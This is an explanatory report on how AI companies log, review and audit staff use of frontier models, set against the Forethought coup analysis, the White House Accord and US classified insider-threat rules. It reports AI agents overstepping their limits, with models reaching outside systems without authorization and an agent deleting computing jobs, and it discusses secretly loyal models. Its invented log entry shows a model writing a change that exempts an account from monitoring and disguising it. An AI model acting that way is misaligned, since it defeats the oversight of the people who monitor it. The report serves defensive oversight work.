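# Enforcing the Recording of Staff Use of Frontier AI Models: Boards, Auditors, Regulators and Courts

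## What AI companies record about staff use, and who could check it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees use these models heavily to write code, run experiments and analyse the results of safety tests, often before the public can use them. Internal deployment means making a model available only inside the company that developed it.

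Staff use some models that companies never release to the public. One kind is the helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests that the public version is trained to refuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Companies have good reasons to keep one. For example, refusals get in the way when a team is measuring how much a model could help a bioterrorist. But anyone with access to a helpful-only model has a very capable assistant that won't refuse their requests.

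Insider misuse occurs when someone with legitimate access to a model uses it for a purpose the company has not authorized. This definition is harder to apply to a chief executive than to a junior engineer, because the chief executive normally decides what the company authorizes.

The basic tool against insider misuse is the usage record, a stored log of who used a model, when, with what permissions, and what they asked and got back. A log deters very little if nobody reads it. The company's security team, internal auditors and board could read it, as could independent auditors, government agencies and courts outside the company. A whistleblower may also take its contents to any of these outside readers. The internal and external readers differ greatly in what they can see and what they can do about it.

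### One log entry, field by field

The entry below is invented. An ordinary corporate logging system could capture every field in it.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 02:12 to 02:47 | Whether the session fits the person's usual hours |
| Person | Employee 4471, research engineer, signed in with a hardware key | Whether one identifiable human started the session |
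| Model | Unreleased model, helpful-only version | Which safeguards were missing |
| Permission | Granted 3 March for 14 days by the employee's manager, to measure biology knowledge | Whether the permission was live and what it covered |
| Tools | Code execution; write access to the company's code | What the model could do besides answer |
| Request | Change the monitoring service so that it skips jobs from one named account, and describe the change as routine cleanup | Whether the use matches the permission |
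| Response | The model wrote the change and the description | Whether the model complied |
| Action | One code change submitted at 02:44 | Where to look for damage |
| Storage | Copy in a separate system that researchers cannot edit; deletion on 13 April | Whether the entry is trustworthy, and for how long it exists |

The login is genuine and the permission is still active, so an access review (a periodic check that each person's permissions are still needed and approved) would find nothing wrong. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the request with the purpose on the permission, because biology measurements don't require changes to monitoring code. If the log recorded the time, the person and the model but not the text of the request, the reviewer would see only that an engineer was using the model late.

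The retention period also affects who can check the records. Thirty days is sensible for a security team that reads alerts every morning, but an auditor who visits once a quarter could easily arrive after the entry is gone.

If the account named in a log entry belongs to a vice president, a security analyst can read the entry but may be in no position to question the vice president about it.

Even a perfect log covers only use that passes through the logged system. Someone who can copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, can run it on a machine that keeps no log. AI agents also make it harder to record who used a model. One person's instruction can set off thousands of automated requests, and unless the system links each request to that person, the log will list a piece of software as the user.

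### Why company leaders are part of the threat

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or a single person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy. This would do far more harm than an engineer stealing trade secrets with a model's help. The paper names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

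Coups are hard, the argument goes, because even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms top human experts could replace these people and simply obey. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy were as computationally efficient as a human brain. A leader with that workforce would not need many willing humans, so their power to refuse would no longer constrain the leader.

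Forethought describes three developments that would raise the risk. Institutions, most worryingly armies, could adopt AI systems loyal only to their leader. AI systems could have secret loyalties, serving one person's agenda while passing every test. And a few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

The risk of secretly loyal AI comes mainly from company leaders. A chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors until some later model ran military systems, and no other human would need to know. The executive might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Getting exclusive access to powerful AI would be even easier. An executive could reserve the newest model for a small circle, citing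 security or productivity, then use it for political strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these coup scenarios all depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time, and the two loyalty scenarios also require governments or armies to put AI into key positions. A reader who doubts that a coup could happen can still accept that the people with the most to gain from misusing an unreleased model also have the most control over who sees them use it.

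Forethought recommends that developers write into their models' specifications that the models will not assist a coup. It says models that do AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends security that prevents unauthorized use of models without guardrails, including by senior executives, and says companies should share information about how they use their computing power.

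The measures on that headline list are hard to carry out without logging, which the list omits. To show that nobody used a guardrail-free model without permission, a company must know who used it. Rules that rely on a model's refusals also have no effect on a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, so the usage record may be the only trace of how staff used it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It answers that some safeguards, such as government oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that leaders may only start to contemplate a takeover when they see a clear opportunity. The second point is probably the best argument for recording executives' use, because a record could discourage early, exploratory steps before anyone has decided to attempt a takeover. But it would do so only if executives expect someone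 to read it, and they have no reason to expect that if they can switch the log off.

### Adler's proposal and what companies say they do

In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, comes to logging mainly out of concern about the models themselves. Companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code, including code for the systems meant to contain those models, and a deceptive model could weaken that code. Adler reviewed what companies had made public and concluded that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise.

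Adler says companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) and follow up on anything concerning. These steps all happen after the model has been used. Adler also describes a stronger version, likely to be necessary before long, in which every internal use runs inside a control system that can intervene in the most urgent interactions while they are happening.

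Adler argues that even purely internal use of AI can harm outsiders, because it is less like a carmaker driving a faulty prototype around its own campus than like a biology lab working with new pathogens, which can leak. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought aircraft testing a better comparison, since a plane must eventually fly and can then damage its surroundings. Adler answered that the lab comparison also conveys that a breach of containment might be irreparable. Whether the harm is reversible affects how quickly someone has to read the logs. A review the following week can only establish what happened if the harm is irreversible, though it may be enough if the harm can be undone.

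Companies could also raise practical objections. A complete log gathers a firm's research secrets in one place, making it a target for theft, and staff may experiment less freely if they know that colleagues can read every prompt. Both are reasons to restrict who reads the log, more than reasons not to keep one. Volume is a harder problem, because no human team can read everything that thousands of employees and their agents produce. AI can do the first pass, but somebody then has to make sure that the people under review don't control that AI.

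Adler's proposal also applies to insider misuse, except that an employee who answers to a suspected executive is a poor choice to examine the logs. Any competent employee can do so when the suspect is a model.

In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave AI companies a list of safeguards for broad internal deployment and asked them to tick all that they required. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded. Only one company ticked logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. That company and one other said they restrict helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. None ticked live monitoring or analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity.

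OpenAI ticked no boxes and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, models that reach or are on course to reach a level it calls "Critical" need additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company releases them. OpenAI said it had no model at that level. Another company answered that its safeguards vary with the product, the type of harm and the use case.

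These are the companies' own descriptions, and they are a year old. An empty box doesn't prove that a company lacks a practice, since ordinary security systems probably capture some model use anyway. One company claimed to record all use, but no company claimed to analyze everything it recorded. The institute also asked about outside safety tests, and one company said it finished them only after it had deployed the model broadly to its own staff.

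### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the largest American developers promised a structure for checking their own controls. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is two pages long, including a page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI.

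The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** In the wording reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company must "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
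2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** The outsider assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the committee oversees the teams that operate the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

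This chain is sensible in principle, and large companies have long used a similar one for their accounts. But it covers only the behaviour of models, because the controls in the first layer concern that behaviour and the other three layers check those controls. The accord does not address cases where the model works as intended but a person misuses it, as in the invented log entry, where the model followed the engineer's instruction.

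The accord does not oblige a company to look for misuse by insiders, although a company that builds the monitoring will hold much of the data it needs to catch them. "Deployment" could be read generously to include internal deployment, and a company watching for biosecurity risks would probably notice a human who asks for a pathogen. But an insider could also quietly exempt an account from monitoring, which involves no biology, chemistry or outside network.

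The signatories' emphasis was a response to recent misbehavior by AI models. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing third-party systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents from testing.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards. Some state laws already impose binding reporting duties, but the accord does not add to them.

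Reactions differed mostly over what should come next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step that leaves other governance questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the risks.

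Trump told reporters that it is very hard for somebody to "get into these models", which seems inconsistent with the accord's request that outside evaluators assess the controls on them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch bad uses. But investigators who arrive after the fact need a record of use, and the accord's reported terms do not require companies to keep one.

### Recording, reviewing, reporting and sanctioning

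It is easy to say that a company "monitors" its staff and leave open which of four jobs it actually does.

Recording means keeping a complete log entry that the person it describes cannot alter or delete. Reviewing means that somebody else reads the entry and compares it with what the person was allowed to do. Internal audit, which tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, can check whether this review happens. Reporting means passing a finding to someone with authority over the person concerned, inside or outside the company. Sanctioning means that someone with that authority imposes a consequence, such as loss of access, dismissal or prosecution.

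Each stage can fail while the others work. The company that told the Future of Life Institute it logs everything did not claim to review everything. The accord provides for review and for reports to a board committee, but its remedy is to fix "issues" rather than to discipline anyone. OpenAI is an example of failure at the last stage. The New York Times reported, in Basu's summary, that executives there brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings concerned models rather than misuse by staff, but they followed the same route. Employees reported a problem to the people whose plans the warnings would have slowed.

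In the invented log entry, a security analyst could record and review the engineer's use, and could probably get the engineer's access revoked the same day. If the exempted account belongs to the vice president, the report has to go to someone the vice president cannot overrule. Only the directors can impose a sanction from inside the company if the account is the chief executive's.

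## How a security team turns usage records into alerts and investigations

Software usually flags a usage record before anyone reads it, and the first person to read it is usually a security analyst. Much of the work is deciding which few records are worth a person's time.

### From log entry to closed case

In the invented log entry, a research engineer with active permission for biology tests used a helpful-only model at 02:12 to change the company's monitoring service so that it skipped jobs from one account.

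The company's systems first copy each usage record to a central store that also holds records of logins, file transfers and code changes. Federal rules require much the same on classified networks. The security team needs the code records to tell whether a change took effect, because the model session shows only what an engineer asked for.

Software then compares the entry with a baseline, a statistical picture of normal activity for this engineer and for a peer group of people with similar jobs. Suppose the engineer submits 6 code changes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2. A day with 12 changes is three standard deviations above the average, which is unusual for this person. The peer group is also needed because 12 changes may be ordinary for the whole team in the week before a launch, and because a new employee has no history. The software combines many comparisons like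 these into an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The engineer made only one change that night, so this entry would stand out only for its hour.

An analyst then triages the alert by spending a few minutes looking for a harmless explanation, such as the engineer being on call or having permission that covers the work. Most alerts are closed at this stage. If the analyst finds no such explanation, they open a case, save copies of the records before routine deletion removes them, and limit who can see the file.

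The analyst can establish what the account did but normally has no authority to discipline anyone, so a serious case goes to the legal department and human resources. Lawyers work out what employment and privacy law allow and whether the company must tell a regulator. Human resources arranges the interview and any disciplinary process. Whoever closes the case should record the outcome (misuse, harmless, or impossible to tell) and the reason. AI companies have published a fair amount about the steps up to triage and very little about the steps after it.

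### What rules, statistics and language models can infer

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever someone uses a helpful-only model after their permission expires. Rules are cheap and easy to explain to a lawyer, but they catch only what someone anticipated. The invented entry would pass unless somebody had written a rule about changes to monitoring code. A broken rule also doesn't show intent, since a thief and a forgetful employee could both use a model after their permission expires. Rules can also weaken over time as teams add exceptions to silence false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

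Behavioural analytics measures how unusual an action is by comparing it with a baseline. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) uses a typical design, training a model only on normal activity so that it can pick out whatever fits the pattern badly. People behave unusually for many innocent reasons, such as a deadline, a new project or a sick child, so an anomaly score is a reason to look into an action but weak evidence of bad intent.

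A language model can read the request itself. In the invented entry, the engineer asked the model to describe the change as routine cleanup. This suggests concealment, which the time of day and the number of changes would not reveal. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar check on code, in which a Claude model reviews proposed changes for problems including mismatches between their stated purpose and actual effects.

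A transcript shows only apparent intent. A colleague running an authorized test of the monitoring service might type the same words as someone who meant harm. To tell the two apart, someone has to look up the permission and ask the person who granted it.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 6,000 staff and 3 of them misuse a model in a given month. A detector scores each person once a month, catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 63 people that month, about 60 of them wrongly.

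The detector produces on average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 true alerts and 0.01 × 5,997 ≈ 60 false ones, so 2.7 / (2.7 + 60), or about 4%, of its alerts are true.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2.7 | 60 | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 6 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.045% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50% |

Catching every misuser barely raises the share of correct alerts, because nearly all the alerts are about the 5,997 people who did nothing wrong. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector can flag only 2.7 innocent people a month, a false-alarm rate of 0.045%, or about one in 2,200.

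In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this point about detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be. Erbacher says the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day failed because they could not get that rate below about one in a thousand.

A small team can manage 63 alerts a month, but real systems rarely score each person only once a month. If the same detector scored each person on each of 20 working days, it would produce 120,000 scores and about 1,200 false alerts. If each misuser's activity showed up on only one day, there would still be 2.7 true alerts, so about 0.2% of alerts would be true.

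A company that punished people based on the first alert alone would be wrong more than nine times in ten. A second check improves those odds a lot. If triage cleared 95% of the innocent people flagged in the monthly example and kept 90% of the misusers, about 3 false alerts and 2.4 true ones would remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

### Tests on synthetic data

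Companies rarely share records of real insiders, so researchers often test detectors on a synthetic dataset from the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains a fictional organization's activity logs for about a year and a half, starting in January 2010.

*Insight-LLM* (2025), which tests a detector built with language models, describes two versions of the dataset. One has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted by hand for 70 employees. The other has 2,000 employees and 79.9 million activities, including 10,306 abnormal ones for 99 employees. The researchers trained the detector on the 2010 records, tested it on the first half of 2011 and classified each activity separately.

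In the smaller version only about one activity in 4,500 is abnormal, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a useless measure here. A detector with the 90% and 1% rates from the worked example, applied to each activity, would raise about 328,000 false alerts and 6,600 true ones.

The data has other weaknesses. A detector can score well by learning the behavior that experts scripted for the malicious employees, but real insiders may not behave that way. In the smaller version, 7% of employees are malicious, far more than any company would expect. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the dataset has no logs from the systems that verify logins, no record of files gathered on a machine before someone takes them, and no social engineering (tricking colleagues into giving access). The dataset also simulates an office of 2010, so it contains no records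 of staff using AI models.

*OrgForge-IT* is a newer synthetic test for language models. It keeps a fixed set of facts so that researchers can verify its records. Without those facts, a language model inventing a company's paperwork might put the same incident at 3am in a chat and at 9am in a support ticket, with no way to tell which is right. Of the benchmark's 2,904 records, 96.4% are noise, and some scenarios require a model to connect events separated in time. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), language models searched synthetic system logs in which 1% of the messages signalled an insider threat.

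Those proportions of bad cases make a detector's alerts look more reliable. If it again caught 90% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 48% of its alerts would be right where 1% of cases are bad, and about 77% where 3.6% are, compared with 4% in the company of 6,000. A synthetic test can show that one detector beats another, but not what share of alerts would be right at an AI company.

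### What a flood of false alarms does to reviewers

People who see mostly false alarms stop looking carefully. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on this alert fatigue, defines two rates for measuring it. One is the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the other, the uninvestigated rate, is the share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision. The survey treats the rarity of real attacks as a main cause of alert fatigue.

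The best-known field study, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), is a qualitative study of analysts' perspectives, so the figure in its title is better read as their impression of the job than as a measured rate. One proposed remedy for false positives is risk-based alerting, which adds up weak signals about one user or machine and alerts only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines this approach with data from a real corporation.

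AI companies have seen the same effect among their own staff. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's February report acknowledges that this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users have become less cautious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) disclosed that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

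### Why AI researchers are hard to baseline

At an AI company, an employee who spends the afternoon asking how to culture a pathogen may be a red-teamer, whose job is to send harmful prompts and see whether the model complies. The same session would be a clear anomaly at a bank, but here the content of a prompt is nearly useless as a warning sign on its own. Comparing each session with the specific project that the employee's permission covers makes more sense than exempting red-teamers from alerts, because they also have the best access to helpful-only models.

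Agents make the baseline less reliable in a different way. An engineer may start an agent at six in the evening and go home while it works through the night, perhaps starting further agents of its own, all under the engineer's account. Investigators can then infer little from activity at 02:12 about where the engineer was or what they wanted. A sudden thousandfold rise in requests may mean only that the engineer has adopted a new tool. The logging system has to separate what the person typed from what the agents did next, because otherwise the baseline will mostly reflect the agents' activity.

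Peer groups in AI research are also small and unstable. If only four people in the company run a certain kind of biology test, their average is a poor guide to what is normal. A new model can change everyone's habits within a week.

### What developers have published about screening internal use

OpenAI reported in 2026 on its first five months of monitoring coding agents inside the company, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Among tens of millions of trajectories (the full sequences of steps an agent takes on a task), about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. OpenAI sent these conversations to its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many of them came from deliberate red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered the highest alert level.

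OpenAI said its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. This goes well beyond what companies reported in the Future of Life Institute's survey of November 2025, in which none claimed to analyse all internal interactions. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. That is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and someone misusing a model is unlikely to report it.

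A pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) included a section on automatic monitoring of Claude Code inside the company, and the February 2026 report gives numbers. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false positives, and software summarized the rest for a researcher, who also read about 20 transcripts, or roughly one for every 500 flags. In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks and at least 98% of those in two smaller sets, but Anthropic had not evaluated the false-positive filter.

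By April, according to an alignment risk update from Anthropic, the first stage flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of monitored traffic, depending on the monitor. For one monitor, the second stage discarded 95% of the flags. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. When Anthropic put five staged attacks into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. It did not pass on two real incidents in which a model had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it concentrates on a few high-risk scenarios. It could also drop human misuse that falls outside those scenarios.

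*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the criteria that Anthropic's monitors were using by August 2026. The monitors look for severe violations of the user's intent, deception of the user, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security and attempts to make AI agents harder to observe. The first three criteria apply when the model acts against the user, so they don't cover a model that faithfully carries out an employee's malicious request. The last two would probably catch the invented entry, because it weakens a monitoring system. They would probably miss an executive using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, especially since Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, though it logs most of that use.

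Anthropic's security team separately runs systems aimed at outside attackers and malicious insiders. The February report describes these systems in one paragraph and gives no alert counts. Follow-up on the AI monitors' findings is loosely defined. Staff post a finding on internal Slack and weigh "a variety of factors" in deciding how hard to investigate. Anthropic has not tested how well those investigations work.

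Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains the clearest public commitment on human misuse. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to build central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It calls this "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, so coverage may still be incomplete on that date.

A security team can also search stored records for incidents that daily monitoring missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That search was about the models' behaviour, but a company that kept its records could search them for human misuse in the same way.

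### What a reviewer outside the team would need

Directors and auditors can't reread the transcripts, and they can't easily check a security team's claim that it investigates every serious alert. A few numbers would make the claim easier to check.

| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Alerts opened, by detector and severity | A sudden fall, which may mean that someone raised a threshold or switched a detector off |
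| Median time to closure, with the slowest cases listed | Cases that stay open longer than the company keeps the records |
| Share closed without inquiry | Alerts that someone dismissed without checking the permission or contacting anyone |
| Share never investigated | A backlog that the closure times leave out |
| Accounts exempted from logging or alerts | Who approved each exemption, why, and when it ends |
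| Staged cases that reached a human | Whether the whole chain works, including the filters |

Each number is easy to misread by itself. A median closure time of four minutes could mean that the team is excellent or that it routinely dismisses alerts as false positives without investigating them, and the share closed without inquiry helps to tell which. The numbers also depend on definitions. Anthropic flags about 1% of monitored traffic, and OpenAI's moderate alerts cover less than 0.01% of trajectories, but the companies count different things at different levels of severity, so comparing these rates is almost no help in judging which has the better-behaved staff or models.

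The list of exempted accounts may be the most valuable item, because an exempt account produces no alerts and its user therefore appears to have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's February report mentions a small minority of employees who had opted out of its coding monitor, for example because they handled user data needing stronger privacy protection. That reason is legitimate, but a reviewer should still be able to see it.

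For eleven months, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for contractors who rate its models' answers. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Worse, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flags, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

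In the other incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletions. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

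## What the US government requires of insider monitoring on classified networks

US agencies that handle classified information must be able to monitor what each person does on a classified network, combine that with what else they know about the person, and let outsiders check how they do this. AI companies largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor their own staff.

### The leaks behind the rules

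In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Defences against hackers did not prevent this because Manning had permission to use the networks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). It requires every agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee their protection, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, assess its own compliance each year and allow independent assessments.

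The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write standards that bind the whole executive branch. The resulting policy and 26 minimum standards came out in November 2012, and the Task Force reprints them in its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. The policy defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States, so it covers careless employees as well as spies.

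In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's privileges, leaked files from the National Security Agency. In February 2014 the White House issued a memorandum on reducing the risk of high-impact disclosures. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the memorandum among the governing documents. Also in February 2014, the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for sensitive government computers, issued Directive 504, the technical rule on monitoring.

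The framework has been stable since then. The committee reissued Directive 504 in September 2021, and the Task Force's 2024 guidance still covers the 26 standards of 2012 in turn. As of July 2026, the regulations for contractors were still based on the 2011 order.

### What an agency has to build

The agency head names the senior official in writing. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) says this official should have direct access to the agency head and enough rank to deal as a peer with the offices that hold the data. A security analyst at an AI company who finds a problem involving a vice president usually has neither that access nor that rank.

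The official oversees an analysis team, usually called a hub, which combines records normally kept in separate offices. These include computer logs, building access, security violations, foreign travel, financial disclosures, disciplinary files and, where they exist, polygraph results. Combining these records can clear people as well as incriminate them. For example, a recent transfer may explain why someone suddenly started opening unfamiliar files. A small agency can meet the standard by having people from each office bring paper files to a meeting.

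In the case of the invented log entry, a hub would let the analyst check the engineer's story without asking the engineer's manager, who might be involved.

User activity monitoring supplies the most detailed data. Directive 504 defines it as the ability to observe and record a person's actions "at any time, on any device" that accesses government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, based on the 2014 text, lists five capabilities:

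1. Recording keystrokes.
2. Capturing the full content of applications, such as email and chat.
3. Capturing the screen.
4. File shadowing, which means tracking a document even after someone renames or moves it.
5. Tying all of this to a specific user.

The 2024 guide keeps the first four but lists the fifth as the ability to set alerts on user activity. Analysts then have to deal with false alarms.

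The guide warns agencies against treating ordinary audit logs as a substitute. Audit logs record that someone signed in, opened a file or changed a permission, but usually not what they typed or read. An AI company that recorded the time, the person and the model but not the prompt would not meet this standard. Keystroke records would also help distinguish an engineer's own requests from those made by the engineer's agents.

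Cleared staff (people the government has approved to see classified information) must sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and use the results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on each network repeats the warning. The Justice Department's banner says users should expect no privacy, even for files stored on the machine. The agreements and banners make the evidence easier to use later, and they ensure staff know they may be watched.

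The guide's most useful advice for an AI company concerns system administrators. Only a few people should know what triggers the alerts, and the agency should keep this from its information technology staff in particular, because they include the largest concentration of users with special privileges, even though they also install the monitoring software. Some agencies store monitoring data on a separate network for the same reason. To "watch the watchers", as the guide puts it, several also have supervisors, peers or outside staff review the monitoring analysts' work.

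Task Force assessors visit agencies, test them against the standards and report to an interagency steering committee, which reports to the President. By 2024 the Task Force had experience with more than 97 departments and agencies. Under the order, it must consult an agency's head before examining that agency's systems, so it cannot carry out surprise inspections. The order sets no penalty for an agency that fails and creates no right enforceable in court.

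The regime is also weaker for the most senior officials. The standards' definition of a cleared employee excludes the President and Vice President. Agency heads are covered, but they approve the monitoring policy, receive the yearly progress report and appoint the senior official who would have to monitor them.

### How the duty reaches private companies

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, places a similar duty on every commercial or educational organization to which the government grants access to classified information. These contractors must set up an insider threat program, monitor activity on their classified systems, and warn users about the monitoring through banners and agreements.

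The rule for contractors is less strict in places. It allows monitoring to be "either automated or manual" and does not itself list the capabilities in Directive 504, although the agencies that oversee contractors can draw on the committee's publications in their guidance. Contractors must also limit access to the automated monitoring logs to "privileged users". This keeps most staff out of the logs but may give access to the same administrators whom the guide for agencies treats as a special risk.

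Government reviewers have more power over a contractor than the Task Force has over an agency. Under the rule's section on *Procedures*, they can arrive unannounced, and a contractor must take part in reviews to stay eligible for classified work. When the government investigates someone, the company must hand over relevant security, computer and personnel records and arrange private interviews with employees. A separate regulation, *Insider threat program*, requires the overseeing agencies to verify that each company has appointed an official to run its program.

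Company leaders keep considerable control. The senior management official appoints the person who runs the insider threat program and certifies to the government each year that the company has inspected itself and corrected the problems it found. Most other executives and major shareholders do not need a clearance if the overseeing agency agrees. The governing board can pass a resolution that excludes them from classified information and affirms that they cannot adversely affect classified contracts. This protects the secrets, but excluded executives should not be using the monitored network, so the monitoring there does not record what they do elsewhere in the company.

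The monitoring requirements apply only to systems that handle classified information and to the people cleared to use them, so they do not cover most of what happens inside an AI company. They do not cover even sensitive government information if it is unclassified. An unreleased model is normally a trade secret, and outside special cases such as nuclear weapons data, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produced by or for it. A developer could therefore comply fully by monitoring ten cleared engineers while thousands of their colleagues used a stronger model unmonitored.

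Little is public about which frontier developers hold these clearances, though their sales to government give some clues. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies working in classified environments already used them. The next month the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Neither announcement shows how much of a developer's workforce is cleared, because a model can run in a cloud provider's classified data centre with few of the developer's staff involved.

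### Jack Teixeira and the missing reports

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He used his top-secret clearance to read intelligence unrelated to his job, then posted it to friends on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread online.

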